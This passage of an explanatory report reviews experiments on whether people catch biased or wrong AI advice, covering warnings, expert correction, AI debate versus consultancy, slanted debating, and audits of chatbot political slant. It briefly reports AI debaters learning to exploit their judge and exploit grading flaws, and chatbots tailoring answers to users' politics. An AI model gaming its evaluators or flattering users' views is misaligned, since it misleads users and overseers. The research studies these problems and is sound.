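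Even so, warnings seem to have worked better here than in the essay experiments, where they failed to stop a biased writing assistant from shifting people's opinions. The likely reason is that people classifying tissue can check the AI's answers, while essay writers have no correct opinion to check suggestions against. Someone who has been warned can see that most of the cells are dark and realise that the AI has given the answer for light ones. After a few such pictures, the person knows when to distrust the AI and what to answer instead.

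Vicente and Matute's experiments include a small test of this explanation. Once the AI was off, participants also classified five pictures with equal numbers of dark and light cells, which had no right answer. People who had used the AI leaned towards its bias on these pictures more than people who had not, and warnings did not reliably reduce this. In the second experiment, for example, warned people gave the answer that matched the AI's bias 59% of the time and unwarned people 66%. Since warned people showed the bias slightly less, a larger study might find some benefit. But the warnings seem to have helped more where people could check the answers.

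The task can't show whether warnings do harm, because people made very few mistakes on their own and would have lost nothing by ignoring the AI completely. With a harder task, a warning could lead people to reject good advice as well as bad. Vicente and Matute cite an experiment by Gaba and colleagues in which a warning about bias made people less likely to trust a fair model.

### Teachers correcting a grade

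Many rules for AI assume that an expert will catch its mistakes. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, tested this assumption with 1,339 teachers in Greece. Each teacher saw one student's exercise, a list showing which of its five answers were right, and a suggested grade of 5 out of 10, said to come from either a colleague or an algorithm. For some teachers, four answers were right, so the fair grade was 8 and the suggested grade was too harsh. For others, only one was right, so the fair grade was 2 and the suggestion was too lenient. The teachers then gave their own grade.

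| Suggested grade | Average distance from fair grade, colleague's suggestion | Average distance from fair grade, algorithm's suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Too harsh | 1.4 points | 1.6 points |
| Too lenient | 1.9 points | 1.8 points |

After adjusting for differences between the teachers, the researchers found that the harsh grade left teachers 0.3 points, or 22%, further from the fair grade when it came from the algorithm than when it came from a colleague. The source made no reliable difference for the lenient grade. The teachers did not do especially well with a colleague's grade either. The suggested grade was three points off, and their own grades were still 1.4 or 1.9 points from the fair one, even though the list showed which answers were right.

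Rigissa Megalokonomou, one of the researchers, suggests in Monash Business School's *AI blind spot* that people read strictness in an AI as a sign of competence. The evidence for this is mixed. Teachers who thought the grader was more able corrected less of the error when the grade was too harsh, but teachers on average rated the algorithm as less able than the colleague, whether the grade was harsh or lenient. Teachers gave these ratings after choosing their own grade, so some may have been justifying that choice.

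Each teacher graded only one exercise, so the experiment tests whether professionals correct an error, which is easier than noticing a bias. A teacher who saw thirty harsh grades in a row might recognise the pattern, or might get used to it and grade more harshly, just as people who worked with the biased algorithm on sad and happy faces became more biased themselves.

The extra deference to the algorithm was clearest among teachers who were under 51, had a postgraduate degree, taught humanities or felt confident with technology. Some of the differences between these groups are uncertain, but they don't support the idea that people who are comfortable with technology supervise it better. Megalokonomou's team is developing training for teachers because she thinks "it's not enough to just tell people AI can be wrong". The results of the third warning experiment support her view.

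Pearson, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *Examining human reliance on artificial intelligence in decision making*, found a similar link with attitudes among 295 members of the public. Participants decided whether 80 faces were real or computer-generated, with advice that supposedly came from people or from an AI. Among those who thought the advice came from an AI, people with fewer worries about AI were worse at telling real faces from generated ones. There was no such link among those who thought the advice came from people.

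Half of the advice was wrong, and the errors went in both directions, so the experiment tested how people respond to noise rather than bias. People agreed with about 30 of the 40 correct pieces of advice and 17 of the 40 incorrect ones, and Pearson and colleagues conclude that people used the advice strategically. But the researchers put accuracy without advice at 67%, and someone that accurate who ignored the advice would still agree with about 27 correct pieces and 13 incorrect ones. The advice therefore seems to have moved people about equally towards right and wrong answers, and their overall accuracy, 66%, was no better than without it.

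### Clinicians and explanations

A clinician often can't check an AI's diagnosis just by looking at the patient. One proposed solution is to have the AI show what its answer is based on, so that the clinician can reject an answer based on something irrelevant. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested this in 2022 and 2023 with 457 American hospital clinicians, according to The Hospitalist. The clinicians read nine descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether each had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that they were right about 73% of the time without AI.

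Patient Safety Learning's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2023) reports that a standard AI with explanations raised diagnostic accuracy by 4.4 percentage points, while a systematically biased AI lowered it by 11.3 points. When the biased AI also gave explanations, accuracy still fell by about nine points, according to AuntMinnie's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*.

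The explanations should have been useful, because some showed that the AI was relying on irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80 (University of Michigan). Jabbour thinks clinicians have to understand both the explanation and what it means. That can be difficult with a medical image. On a chest X-ray, the ribs overlap the lungs, so a clinician may assume that a highlighted area means the AI has found something in the lung. An explanation of one case also doesn't show that the AI makes the same mistake with other elderly patients.

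More recent studies have mostly tested ordinary AI errors rather than a deliberate bias. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% when they saw an AI's predictions, and to 88.5% when they also saw explanations, though the second gain could be due to chance. The AI was helpful overall, so the explanations had fewer errors to expose.

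*Evaluation of a Deep Learning and XAI based Facial Phenotyping Tool* reports a slightly more encouraging result from a study in which people used an AI to help diagnose genetic syndromes from faces. When the AI was wrong, users' confidence fell more if they had seen an explanation. The estimates were too uncertain to confirm this, and a less confident clinician may still give the wrong diagnosis. But the result suggests that explanations could help by making clinicians doubt an answer enough to look for other evidence.

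Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues found that radiologists gave an AI's predictions too little weight, and that the predictions did not improve their performance on average. Such caution would limit the harm from a biased AI, but it also wastes good advice. The researchers conclude that, unless radiologists can learn to use AI better, it is usually best to have either a radiologist or the AI handle each case alone. The cases given to the AI would then have no separate diagnosis that could reveal a bias.

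## Experiments with people judging arguments made by AI

Companies that build AI systems also depend on people to notice wrong answers, because they train the systems on people's verdicts. In a common method, people compare a language model's answers, and training makes the model more likely to give the kind they preferred. If people prefer a wrong answer that sounds right, the model learns to give more answers like it. Companies can have another AI compare the answers instead, but Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, note that an AI's verdicts can be brittle or exploitable.

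Models' answers become harder to judge as the models improve, because more of them are ones the judge could not have produced and cannot easily check. Irving and Askell (2019) point out in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* that a model can mislead such a judge without intending to deceive. If it is trained only on people's verdicts, it may have no standard of truth apart from what people say is best.

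### How debate should help

In debate, two AI systems argue for different answers and a judge picks the winner, which training then rewards. The hope is that judges can follow arguments they could not have thought of themselves. In an example from Irving and Askell, one AI recommends a holiday in Bali and the other recommends Alaska. The second AI objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the first replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The traveller, who may have known neither fact, can now make a better choice.

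Debate works only if it is harder to lie convincingly than to expose a lie. Irving and Askell tried the idea in a game played by people. Two debaters saw a photograph of a cat or a dog, and one of them lied about it to a judge who couldn't see it. The debaters could point to parts of the picture, and at the end each could reveal a single pixel. The honest player usually won by narrowing the disagreement to a smaller and smaller area, until one pixel was enough to expose the lie. Irving and Askell were wary of this result because human liars are bad at inventing details quickly, and an AI might be better at it.

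The judge in this game could check very little, but being able to check something mattered. A judge who could check nothing, as in a debate about a coin toss that only the debaters had seen, could not judge usefully.

Irving and Askell also warned that debate could make a judge's biases worse. If a judge readily accepts misleading evidence for what she already believes, debaters who want to win will supply it. They suspected that debate might improve the verdicts of judges above some level of ability and worsen those of judges below it, and they did not know which group most people would be in. In one of their own trial debates, about theoretical computer science, a layperson misunderstood the question and believed the liar as a result. The honest debater did not notice the misunderstanding, so never corrected it.

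Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which one AI, the consultant, argues for one answer and the judge can often ask it questions. They typically assign the consultant the right answer half the time, so a judge who always agrees with the consultant will be right half the time.

### An adviser that is usually right

Most people use AI systems that are right more than half the time, and such systems are harder to improve on. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, gave 192 people four questions each, on medicine, two areas of law and the invented language Lojban. Each question had two possible answers. Participants made a guess, discussed the question with a language model and answered again. They knew the model was usually right. Its own answer was right on exactly three of each person's four questions.

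Talking to the model raised participants' accuracy from 55% to 71%, but they would have scored 75% by accepting its answer every time. They ended up with the right answer on 72 of the 192 questions that the model had got wrong, or 38%. But the overall figures imply that they ended up with the wrong answer on about 100 of the 576 questions that the model had got right, or 18%. They could tell its right answers from its wrong ones to some extent, but it was right three times as often as it was wrong, and they lost more questions by rejecting its answers than they gained.

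Half of the participants had read the model's arguments for both answers before talking to it. They moved less towards the model's own answer than the others did, and they were more accurate when the model was wrong. This is promising, but the researchers had not planned that comparison in advance. Overall, participants who had read the arguments got 73% of their final answers right, compared with 69% for the others, a difference that chance could explain.

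Recchia and colleagues read the 72 conversations in which people had overcome the model's mistake. In 20, the model had simply given the right answer this time. In 40 others, participants had caught the model contradicting itself, pieced together the answer from its replies, or both. Looking for contradictions can expose random errors, but a biased model may give the same wrong answer however the judge words the question.

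The second experiment gave people much more time and let them check the AI's claims online. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers answered 48 questions each, for at least $17.50 a question. They saw the AI's answer, which was again right 75% of the time, and then spent about 20 minutes researching the question. Half of them also received a list of AI-written questions to guide their research. The list did not help, as people who had it were right 73% of the time, compared with 74% for those without it.

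Researching the AI's answer made people more confident in it on average, even when it was wrong. This also happened to participants who could earn an extra $15 for each right answer. Recchia and colleagues think people became more confident whenever they found support for any of the AI's claims. For example, an answer about contract law might cite three real rules and apply the wrong one. Someone who looked up the rules would find that all three exist.

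Alternatively, the web may be misleading on the same questions that mislead the AI. If so, people could have become more confident in a wrong answer without favouring what they already believed. To separate these explanations, researchers could compare people who see the AI's answer before their research with people who never see it. Recchia and colleagues recruited ten people who worked without AI help, and they were right 73% of the time, about the same as everyone else. Two of the ten scored higher than all 106 people who had seen the AI's answers, and two others did little better than guessing. The group was too small to show whether seeing the answers did harm, but the answers brought no obvious benefit.

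In a more encouraging 2022 experiment by Samuel Bowman and others, people working with a model did better than either people or the model alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that, on factual questions, people who had longer conversations with the model were less likely to be right. They suspect that many participants gave their own answer when they knew it and otherwise accepted the model's. That is a good strategy, but it doesn't require the ability to judge the model's arguments, and its benefit will shrink as models come to know everything their users know.

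### Judges with opposite beliefs

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, tested whether debate helps people who already have opinions about a subject. They recruited 34 people with mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics. The participants judged whether claims were true, for example that homemade cloth masks block fewer particles than surgical ones. The language model GPT-4o played all the debaters and consultants, and could cite reference material in both roles. The table shows how often the participants were right.

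| | Before debate | After debate | Before consultancy | After consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream judges | 64.2% | 71.1% | 63.4% | 55.9% |
| Sceptical judges | 62.0% | 69.0% | 59.3% | 64.3% |
| All judges | 63.2% | 70.1% | 61.4% | 60.0% |

Debate raised both groups' accuracy by about seven percentage points. Mainstream judges were 15.2 points more accurate after debate than after consultancy, and sceptical judges were 4.7 points more accurate, though chance could explain the sceptics' difference. About half of the mainstream judges' difference comes from consultancy making them less accurate, so the larger figure doesn't mean that they learned more from debate than the sceptics did.

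Debate helped mainstream judges mainly by keeping them from abandoning right answers. In both debate and consultancy, they switched from a wrong answer to the right one in about 15 of every 100 sessions. But they switched from right to wrong in only 9 of every 100 debates, compared with 23 of every 100 consultancy sessions, where nobody contradicted a consultant arguing for a false claim.

Rahman and colleagues report results from the consultancy sessions separately for consultants who agreed and disagreed with the judge's first answer. Readers can therefore calculate how often judges rejected the consultant's position, including when the consultant shared the judge's mistake.

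| Consultant argued | Judge rejected a wrong consultant | Judge rejected a right consultant |
|---|---|---|
| For the judge's first answer | 17 of 90 (19%) | 14 of 135 (10%) |
| Against the judge's first answer | 69 of 140 (49%) | 21 of 83 (25%) |

Judges were much worse at telling right consultants from wrong ones when the consultant agreed with them. People may examine welcome arguments less carefully, but knowledge could also explain the result. Judges who disagreed with a wrong consultant had started with the right answer, perhaps because they knew more about the subject than judges who agreed with one. The errors were also about single claims, so judges could reject them without noticing a bias.

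Even so, mainstream judges who began with the wrong answer corrected it about 43% of the time with debate. With a consultant, they corrected it in only 4 of 43 sessions when the consultant defended their mistake, and in 31 of 40 when the consultant argued for the truth. A mistaken judge would do best with an honest consultant, but debate is safer for a judge who can't tell whether the consultant is honest.

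The experiment is a weaker test of bias than its subject, COVID-19, suggests. Sceptics and mainstream judges began with almost the same accuracy, so their general views about COVID-19 had apparently done little to distort their answers to these questions. For example, someone can believe that masks work without knowing how cloth masks compare with surgical ones.

Rahman and colleagues also had GPT-4o judge debates while playing people with the human judges' ages, politics and beliefs about COVID-19. When the debaters knew the judge's persona, these imitation judges were right 78.5% of the time, compared with 70.1% for the human judges and 69.8% for GPT-4o without a persona. GPT-4o may have had an advantage over the human judges because it probably knew as much as the debaters, which were the same model, but that can't explain why the personas helped. With a persona, it agreed with the verdicts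 of the person it was imitating only about two-thirds of the time. The higher accuracy with personas is a good reason to study AI judges further, though a judge that is more accurate about COVID-19 could still be biased on other subjects.

### Correcting a mistaken belief

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) chose unfamiliar subjects on which a mistaken general belief was likely to lead to mistaken specific ones. For example, someone who thinks nobody has ever built a reliable supersonic aircraft will probably doubt that the United States restricted supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s. The researchers asked 507 people about a general belief of this kind and then about a specific one. Most participants then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, while 80 questioned a single copy that acted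 as a consultant.

The table shows how often people chose the right specific statement in the basic debate and consultancy experiments.

| | Number of people | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Debate** | | | |
| Correct general belief | 47 | 61.7% | 70.2% |
| Mistaken general belief | 45 | 20.0% | 44.4% |
| Everyone | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| **Consultancy** | | | |
| Correct general belief | 48 | 60.4% | 58.3% |
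| Mistaken general belief | 32 | 37.5% | 34.4% |
| Everyone | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% |

The rise from 41.3% to 57.6% was statistically reliable, but a score of 57.6% among 92 people is not reliably better than the 50% expected from guessing between two statements. The debate group also started below 50%, so its accuracy would have risen even if everyone had ignored the debate and guessed again.

The way people changed their answers is better evidence that debate helped. Of the 54 people who started with the wrong statement, 19 switched to the right one, while only 4 of the 38 who started with the right statement abandoned it. If people had just been guessing again, they would have switched about equally often in both directions. That is roughly what happened with consultancy, where 16 of 39 people switched from wrong to right and 18 of 41 switched from right to wrong. The consultancy group's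 average confidence still rose from 57 to 73 on a 100-point scale, more than it rose after debate.

Debate reduced the effect of mistaken beliefs, but more than half of the people who began with a mistaken general belief still chose the wrong statement afterwards. Carro and colleagues also tested whether what people learned from a debate carried over to another question on the same subject. Participants' accuracy on the new question was 58.4%, which again could be due to chance.

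The researchers wrote the statements themselves, using reliable sources for the true ones, but no subject experts checked them. At least one "false" statement, that the United States paid for research into supersonic passenger flight and then gave it up as unviable, is partly true. The government funded a supersonic airliner until Congress cancelled the money in 1971. A well-informed judge might have chosen that statement for good reasons.

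### Groups of judges

Irving and Askell asked whether a team could judge better than one person. According to probability theory, a majority vote among three equally accurate people who judge independently is more accurate than one person only if each is right more than half the time. If each is right 60% of the time, the majority will be right 65% of the time, but if each is right only 40% of the time, the majority will be right 35% of the time.

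Carro and colleagues tested this by sorting people from three of their experiments into 72 artificial groups of three, with the members of each group having read the same debate. A simple majority vote was right 43.1% of the time before the debate and 62.5% afterwards. Giving more weight to confident people raised the final figure to 65.3%, the best result with human judges. That gain is only two more groups out of 72, so it is weak evidence that the weighting helps. Most of the improvement came from the debate, since individuals in the same three experiments were right between 54% and 63% of the time after reading one.

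Voting did not reliably correct mistakes that most of a group shared. With votes weighted by confidence, groups in which most people had a correct general belief were right 86% of the time after the debate, compared with 44% for groups in which most people had a mistaken one. The 44% was a large improvement on 19% before the debate, but a company that collected votes from people with the same misconception would still get mostly wrong answers.

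In another experiment, people read a debate and then discussed it in small groups for three to ten minutes. The discussion did not measurably improve their judgments. They were right 63% of the time before it and 62% afterwards.

AI judges did not reliably benefit from debate. Among models with no assigned belief, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, while that of a small model, Gemma 3 4B, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. The larger models probably had many of the facts already, so they had less to gain from a debate. The researchers also told some models to hold a mistaken general belief. The accuracy of one of these, Claude Sonnet 4, fell from 13% before the debates to 8% afterwards, so debate seems to have strengthened the assigned belief. However, the instructions told the model both to keep to the assigned perspective and to change its mind for a good reason, so the result may show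 how it resolved conflicting instructions rather than how it handles a real bias.

Panels of AI judges had the same weakness as groups of people. When every judge was a copy of Claude Sonnet 4, those in the minority tended to give in to the majority, and they did so at least as often when the minority was right as when it was wrong. Increasing the panel from three copies to seven did not reliably help. Discussion did improve panels of seven judges from different models, from 58% to 64%, but these judges also had different personas, so it is unclear which kind of variety mattered.

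### When one side slants its argument

In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) tested whether a debater can win through presentation. AI systems debated who was guilty in four short detective stories, with one side accusing the real culprit and the other accusing an innocent suspect. In most debates, the researchers made one side's presentation misleading, for instance through needless length, technical-sounding language, faulty reasoning or the power of first impressions. Each of the 369 participants read one debate, without reading the story, and chose a suspect.

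The slant moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used it, with a plausible range of 3 to 14 points. This is an average across debates in which that side was right and debates in which it was wrong. The four styles had similar effects, but the experiment was too small to show that any one of them worked on its own. The researchers kept only slanted debates that had changed the verdict of at least one AI judge, so the figure may overstate the effect of an average attempt.

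Unlike most experiments on hidden slants, this one also included unslanted debates, so it gives both a detection rate and a false alarm rate. After choosing a suspect, 55% of people who had read a slanted debate said they had noticed bias, as did 49% of those who had read an unslanted one. The difference could be due to chance, so a report of bias was almost no evidence that the researchers had slanted the debate.

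Only 30% of the people who read a slanted debate correctly named the slanted side, and some of them must have been guessing. Those who named it chose that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. Liu and colleagues suggest that recognising bias may lead people to discount an argument. But participants answered the questions about bias after giving their verdict, so some may have seen a side as biased because they had just rejected it. To find out whether noticing the slant protects people, researchers would have to help some judges, but not others, notice it before they decide.

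Naming the slanted side did not make people more accurate either. People who named it were right 52% of the time, and those who didn't were right 51%. This makes sense, because the slanted side was accusing the real culprit in half of the slanted debates, so someone who rejected an argument because of its style would sometimes reject the truth.

The judges were inaccurate in the unslanted debates too, choosing the culprit in 37 of 72, about as often as they would have by guessing. Liu and colleagues didn't measure whom people would have chosen without a debate, so the experiment can't show whether debate helped or harmed their judgment. It shows only that slanted presentation influences verdicts when two sides argue. A single slanted adviser might well have influenced the judges more.

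People were right 63% of the time when the culprit's accuser spoke first and 41% of the time when the accuser spoke second. Liu and colleagues attribute the difference to speaking order. But the accuser always spoke first in two of the stories and always second in the other two, so people may have found the first two stories easier. Reversing the order for half of the readers of each story would separate these explanations.

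The order of arguments can affect how some debates are judged, though it doesn't always favour the same side. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) used an AI to judge debates on moral and other contentious questions, and it favoured the side that spoke second. The second speaker could answer everything the first had said, and its own last speech went unanswered. Researchers can avoid this by having both sides write at the same time and showing their arguments in both orders, as Carro and colleagues did in the supersonic aircraft debates.

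### Why the results differ

The experiments' results conflict less than their titles suggest, because each experiment compared debate with something different. Rahman and colleagues compared it with a consultant who was wrong half the time, which is fairly easy to improve on. Recchia and colleagues compared a simplified form of debate with a model that was right three times in four, and found no overall gain. Liu and colleagues compared slanted debates with unslanted ones. So debate could be better than listening to a single unreliable adviser, no better than accepting the answers of a good one, and open to manipulation in either case.

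The experiments also differed in how much judges could check. In the detective debates, readers had only what the two sides chose to tell them. Carro and colleagues describe earlier experiments in which debaters argued about a text that the judge couldn't see, and debate did better than consultancy. In some of these, debaters could support their case with verified quotations. Rahman and colleagues note that judges in one such experiment were right up to 88% of the time. A verified quotation works like the pixel in Irving and Askell's game, since a debater who misrepresents a passage risks having an opponent quote it.

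In one of the detective stories, about a stolen necklace, the thief's pointed heels had left marks in the carpet, while the innocent suspect merely had large pockets. Of the 34 people who explained their verdict by physical evidence, 29 chose the thief, compared with 4 of the 16 who gave other reasons. This is a correlation in a small group, and physical evidence gave no advantage in the story about a missing football player. But it fits the idea that judges do better when an argument rests on facts that are harder to explain away.

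The freelancers' online research shows that having evidence available is not enough. They could check the AI's answer against the whole web, but they started searching after reading the answer, and most of them had reason to expect it to be right. Their prior belief therefore came from the AI they were supposed to be checking. Recchia and colleagues think the same could happen to anyone who can guess the AI's answer, even without seeing it. A judge might avoid the problem by researching the question first, or by reading arguments for both answers without knowing which one is the AI's.

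In the experiments by Rahman and Carro, by contrast, people came with their own beliefs, though probably not very strong ones. Carro and colleagues deliberately picked subjects that few people know well, and the judges' views on COVID-19 barely affected their first answers. The experiments therefore show that debate can correct weakly held mistaken beliefs, but they provide little evidence about convictions people have a stake in. Such convictions are hard to test because, as Carro and colleagues point out, the subjects people feel most strongly about often lack an agreed right answer.

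Debate can also help when a judge shares one debater's mistake, because the other debater may argue against it, which a single adviser who made the mistake would not do. This helps only when the two debaters disagree about the mistake. Suppose two systems debate which of two drugs a patient should take, and both assume, like the judge, that the patient needs a drug. Neither has a reason to question that assumption unless doing so would help it win. In most of these experiments, the same model played both sides, so the debaters probably shared many assumptions.

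The debaters in these experiments were given instructions, whereas the original proposal was to train them to win. Irving and Askell warned that an experiment with unpractised debaters could wrongly suggest that honesty wins, because more skilled liars might beat honest debaters. Training has had mixed results so far. Carro and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment in which an AI trained through debate was less likely to exploit flaws in its grading than one trained by a standard method. In another, training with a weaker AI as the judge improved accuracy in mathematics, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge.

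## Audits that measure an AI system's biases from outside

People who read one slanted debate could hardly tell it was slanted. An audit instead measures bias across many outputs, usually by changing one feature of the question at a time. It can find slants far too small for a user to notice, but it needs a standard of fairness and someone or something to rate the answers.

### Why one user rarely sees a small slant

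Suppose a rater scores a chatbot's political answers from −3 (strongly favours the left) to +3 (strongly favours the right), with 0 as neutral. If the scores follow a bell curve with a mean of +0.2 and a standard deviation of 1, about 58% of the answers will lean right and 42% will lean left, compared with 50% each for a chatbot with no slant.

One answer is therefore very weak evidence of a slant. An answer with a score of +1 is only 1.2 times as likely to come from this chatbot as from a fair one, so a user who thought there was a 20% chance of such a slant should raise that to 23%.

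An auditor can average many answers to reduce the noise. The average of n answers has a standard deviation of 1/√n, which statisticians call the standard error. By convention, the auditor reports a slant only if the average is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero, because a fair chatbot would stray that far only 5% of the time. That 5% is the audit's false alarm rate. The auditor also wants a good chance of detecting a real slant, usually 80%, which statisticians call the power of the test. For that, the true slant has to lie another 0.84 standard errors beyond the threshold, because 80% of a bell curve lies above the point 0.84 standard deviations below its centre. So:

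0.2 = (1.96 + 0.84) × 1/√n

√n = 2.8 / 0.2 = 14

n = 196

| Rated answers | Average score needed to report a slant | Chance of detecting a slant of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.96 | 5% |
| 10 | 0.62 | 10% |
| 50 | 0.28 | 29% |
| 100 | 0.20 | 52% |
| 196 | 0.14 | 80% |
| 400 | 0.10 | 98% |

Detecting a slant of a full point would take about 8 answers, while detecting a slant of 0.1 would take 784. A user who asked one political question a day would need more than two years to collect that many, and the chatbot would have to stay the same throughout.

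The calculation assumes the answers are independent. If all 196 are about tariffs, they may reveal a slant on tariffs but little about immigration. It also assumes zero is neutral. If the rater's idea of neutral is off by 0.2, a fair chatbot will probably fail the audit, and collecting more answers will make the auditor more confident in the wrong result.

### Changing one feature of the question

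An auditor can avoid having to define a neutral answer by asking the same question in two versions, A and B, that differ in one feature. Subtracting one answer from the other gives:

difference = (truth + bias A + noise A) − (truth + bias B + noise B)

The truth cancels, leaving the effect of the feature plus some noise. Any bias present in both versions also cancels, so the test can't detect it.

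This method can also save a lot of work. Suppose the answers have a variance of 1, with 0.9 coming from differences between questions and 0.1 from variation in the chatbot's answers to the same question. An auditor who used different questions for each version would need about 392 answers per version to detect a gap of 0.2 between them. Using the same questions for both removes the 0.9, so the difference between two answers has a variance of 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2, and about 39 pairs of answers are enough.

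Wynes, Shah and Milardović used this design in *Large language models exhibit status quo bias in climate-relevant advice*, a paper described in ScholarPeer's *Chatbots Lean Toward the Status Quo* (2026). In one version of a question, a political staffer asks whether to make wind turbines pause while birds migrate, which would reduce the emissions they save by 1%. The chatbot advised against the pause. In the other version, the pause is already policy and the staffer asks whether to repeal it. The same chatbot recommended keeping it. A staffer who saw only one of these answers would have no reason to suspect a bias.

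The researchers wrote 24 such scenarios, varied the size of the trade-off from 1% to 100%, and collected 28,800 answers from six chatbots. The chatbots recommended going ahead about 70% of the time when the plan already existed and 34% when it was new. ScholarPeer reports that the odds of this recommendation were 7.5 times higher for existing plans. The two percentages give an odds ratio of about 4.5, so the larger figure presumably comes from a statistical model that allows for differences between scenarios. Only 6.2% of the variation depended on which chatbot was answering, so a second chatbot would usually have had the same bias.

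This is a bias only if the two versions are comparable. They may not be, because repealing a policy takes time and money, and someone may have studied it carefully before adopting it. Wynes says in the University of Waterloo's *AI chatbots hesitant to recommend change* (2026) that favouring the status quo might be very good for things like proven medical advice, but he is concerned that current policies and habits produce high emissions.

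The same doubt applies to the team's questions about cars. Chatbots were 4.1 times more likely to suggest an electric car to a user whose old car was electric, but that user may already have a charger at home. The researchers call this result tentative, and they found no strong sign of status quo bias in advice about recipes or home heating.

Auditors also need to check that the model doesn't just prefer one of the options regardless of how it is labeled. In a test from *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024), a model chooses between the same two options twice, with a different one marked as the status quo each time. The model shows status quo bias only if it favors an option more when that option is marked.

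Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that models' moral choices were highly sensitive to changes as small as relabelling "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)". They concluded that some earlier findings about models' moral views do not hold up. An auditor who changes a user's race or political party should therefore check that the answers change more than they would after a meaningless edit.

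### Audits of chatbots that people use

Many auditors test models through the interface companies provide for software developers. Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026) describes such a test by the research studio Convovo before the 2026 US midterm elections. Convovo asked two models to name one candidate to vote for in each of nearly 500 races, without hedging. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol picked the Democrat in 97% of its answers, and Grok 4.7 picked the Republican in 92%. The two models chose the same candidate less than 10% of the time.

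OpenAI replied that the test did not reflect what people see in ChatGPT, which has its own instructions and tools. This objection is partly convincing, because ChatGPT itself rarely tells people how to vote. But a model that always picks the same party when forced to choose might still favour that party more subtly in ordinary answers, and Convovo's test doesn't show whether it does.

Ordinary answers can also depend on who is asking. In *AI Pandering* (2026), AI systems posed as users with different political views, which they implied but did not state, and talked to ChatGPT and Grok about immigration, election integrity and vaccine safety. Both chatbots adjusted their answers to fit the user's politics. Researchers can easily change one feature of an invented user at a time, but an invented conservative may be more stereotypical than a real one.

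Princeton researchers used real people instead in *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (Center for Information Technology Policy, 2026). In the last four days before the midterms, they recruited 160 ChatGPT users in five states with competitive Senate races. A browser extension sent questions through each person's own account. Some questions were factual, such as how tariffs had affected the country, and others were requests for advice, such as whom to vote for if the cost of living mattered most.

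ChatGPT can use its memory of earlier conversations to tailor its answers. The researchers sent each question twice with memory on and twice with it off. Two AI judges, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, rated the answers from −3 (favours the Democratic side) to +3 (favours the Republican side). The judges were not told which answers had used memory.

Each question had to be repeated because ChatGPT never gives exactly the same answer twice. If two answers without memory differ by half a point on average, and an answer with memory differs from one without it by the same amount, memory has had no visible effect. Answers with and without memory actually differed by 0.12 standard deviations (about a tenth of a point) more than two answers without memory did.

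On average, memory moved answers 0.10 standard deviations towards the user's own party. That is about 0.08 points, the same as if one answer in twelve moved by a full point and the rest didn't change. The judges found an outright recommendation in only 2 of 576 answers to questions about voting. The slant seems to have come mainly from what the answers emphasised.

No user could have noticed a shift this small by reading the answers they received, especially as it moved towards what they already believed. An auditor who averaged all users' scores could also have missed it, because shifts towards Democrats in some accounts would have partly cancelled shifts towards Republicans in others. The researchers found it because they had asked participants about their politics separately and compared the answers each person received with and without memory.

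The audit may understate how much ChatGPT adapts to its users, because a model can often access the user's name and approximate location even with memory off. It also can't detect a slant that ChatGPT has both with and without memory, since subtracting one answer from the other removes it.

Some of the shift may have been useful. A farmer who asks about a Senate race may want to hear more about farm policy, and an answer that emphasises it could happen to favour one party. This defence is weaker for the question about tariffs, because their effect on the country doesn't depend on who is asking. The overall figures combine both kinds of question.

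The results are preliminary, and the evidence that answers shift towards the user's party is weaker than the evidence that memory changes the answers. An earlier version, quoted by Tameez (2026) in *What does ChatGPT say about the election?*, reported that answers with memory were 3% shorter and cited government websites slightly less often, but the later version reports no substantial differences in sources.

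### Where chatbots get their election news

A chatbot can also pass on the bias of the websites it cites. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, tested seven chatbots with election questions involving twelve partisan websites that look like local newspapers, six leaning left and six leaning right. According to Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026), 48.2% of the 168 answers cited at least one partisan site, but only one answer identified a site as partisan.

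The clearest finding is the lack of warnings about partisan sites. A voter could see the name of a site such as The Alaska Independent without learning that a political group was behind it. In 7.7% of answers, the only source named in the text was a partisan site.

ChatGPT cited a partisan site in 70.8% of its answers and Grok in 29.2%, but the percentages imply only 24 answers per chatbot, so most of the smaller differences between chatbots could be due to chance. The 48.2% is a poor estimate of how often chatbots cite such sites in general, because NewsGuard built the test around those sites.

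The answers cited left-leaning sites three times as often as right-leaning ones (36.3% versus 11.9%). But the left-leaning sites published much more often during the period, so a chatbot that picked relevant articles at random would also have cited them more. To tell whether the chatbots preferred the left, NewsGuard would have to compare each side's share of the citations with its share of the relevant articles.

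NewsGuard has an interest in the result because it sells a browser extension that shows its ratings inside ChatGPT and Gemini. But NPR reported a similar problem. *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates* (Huo, 2026) reports that ChatGPT's answers picked up sites of unknown origin targeting important House races, while Google's products avoided promoting them.

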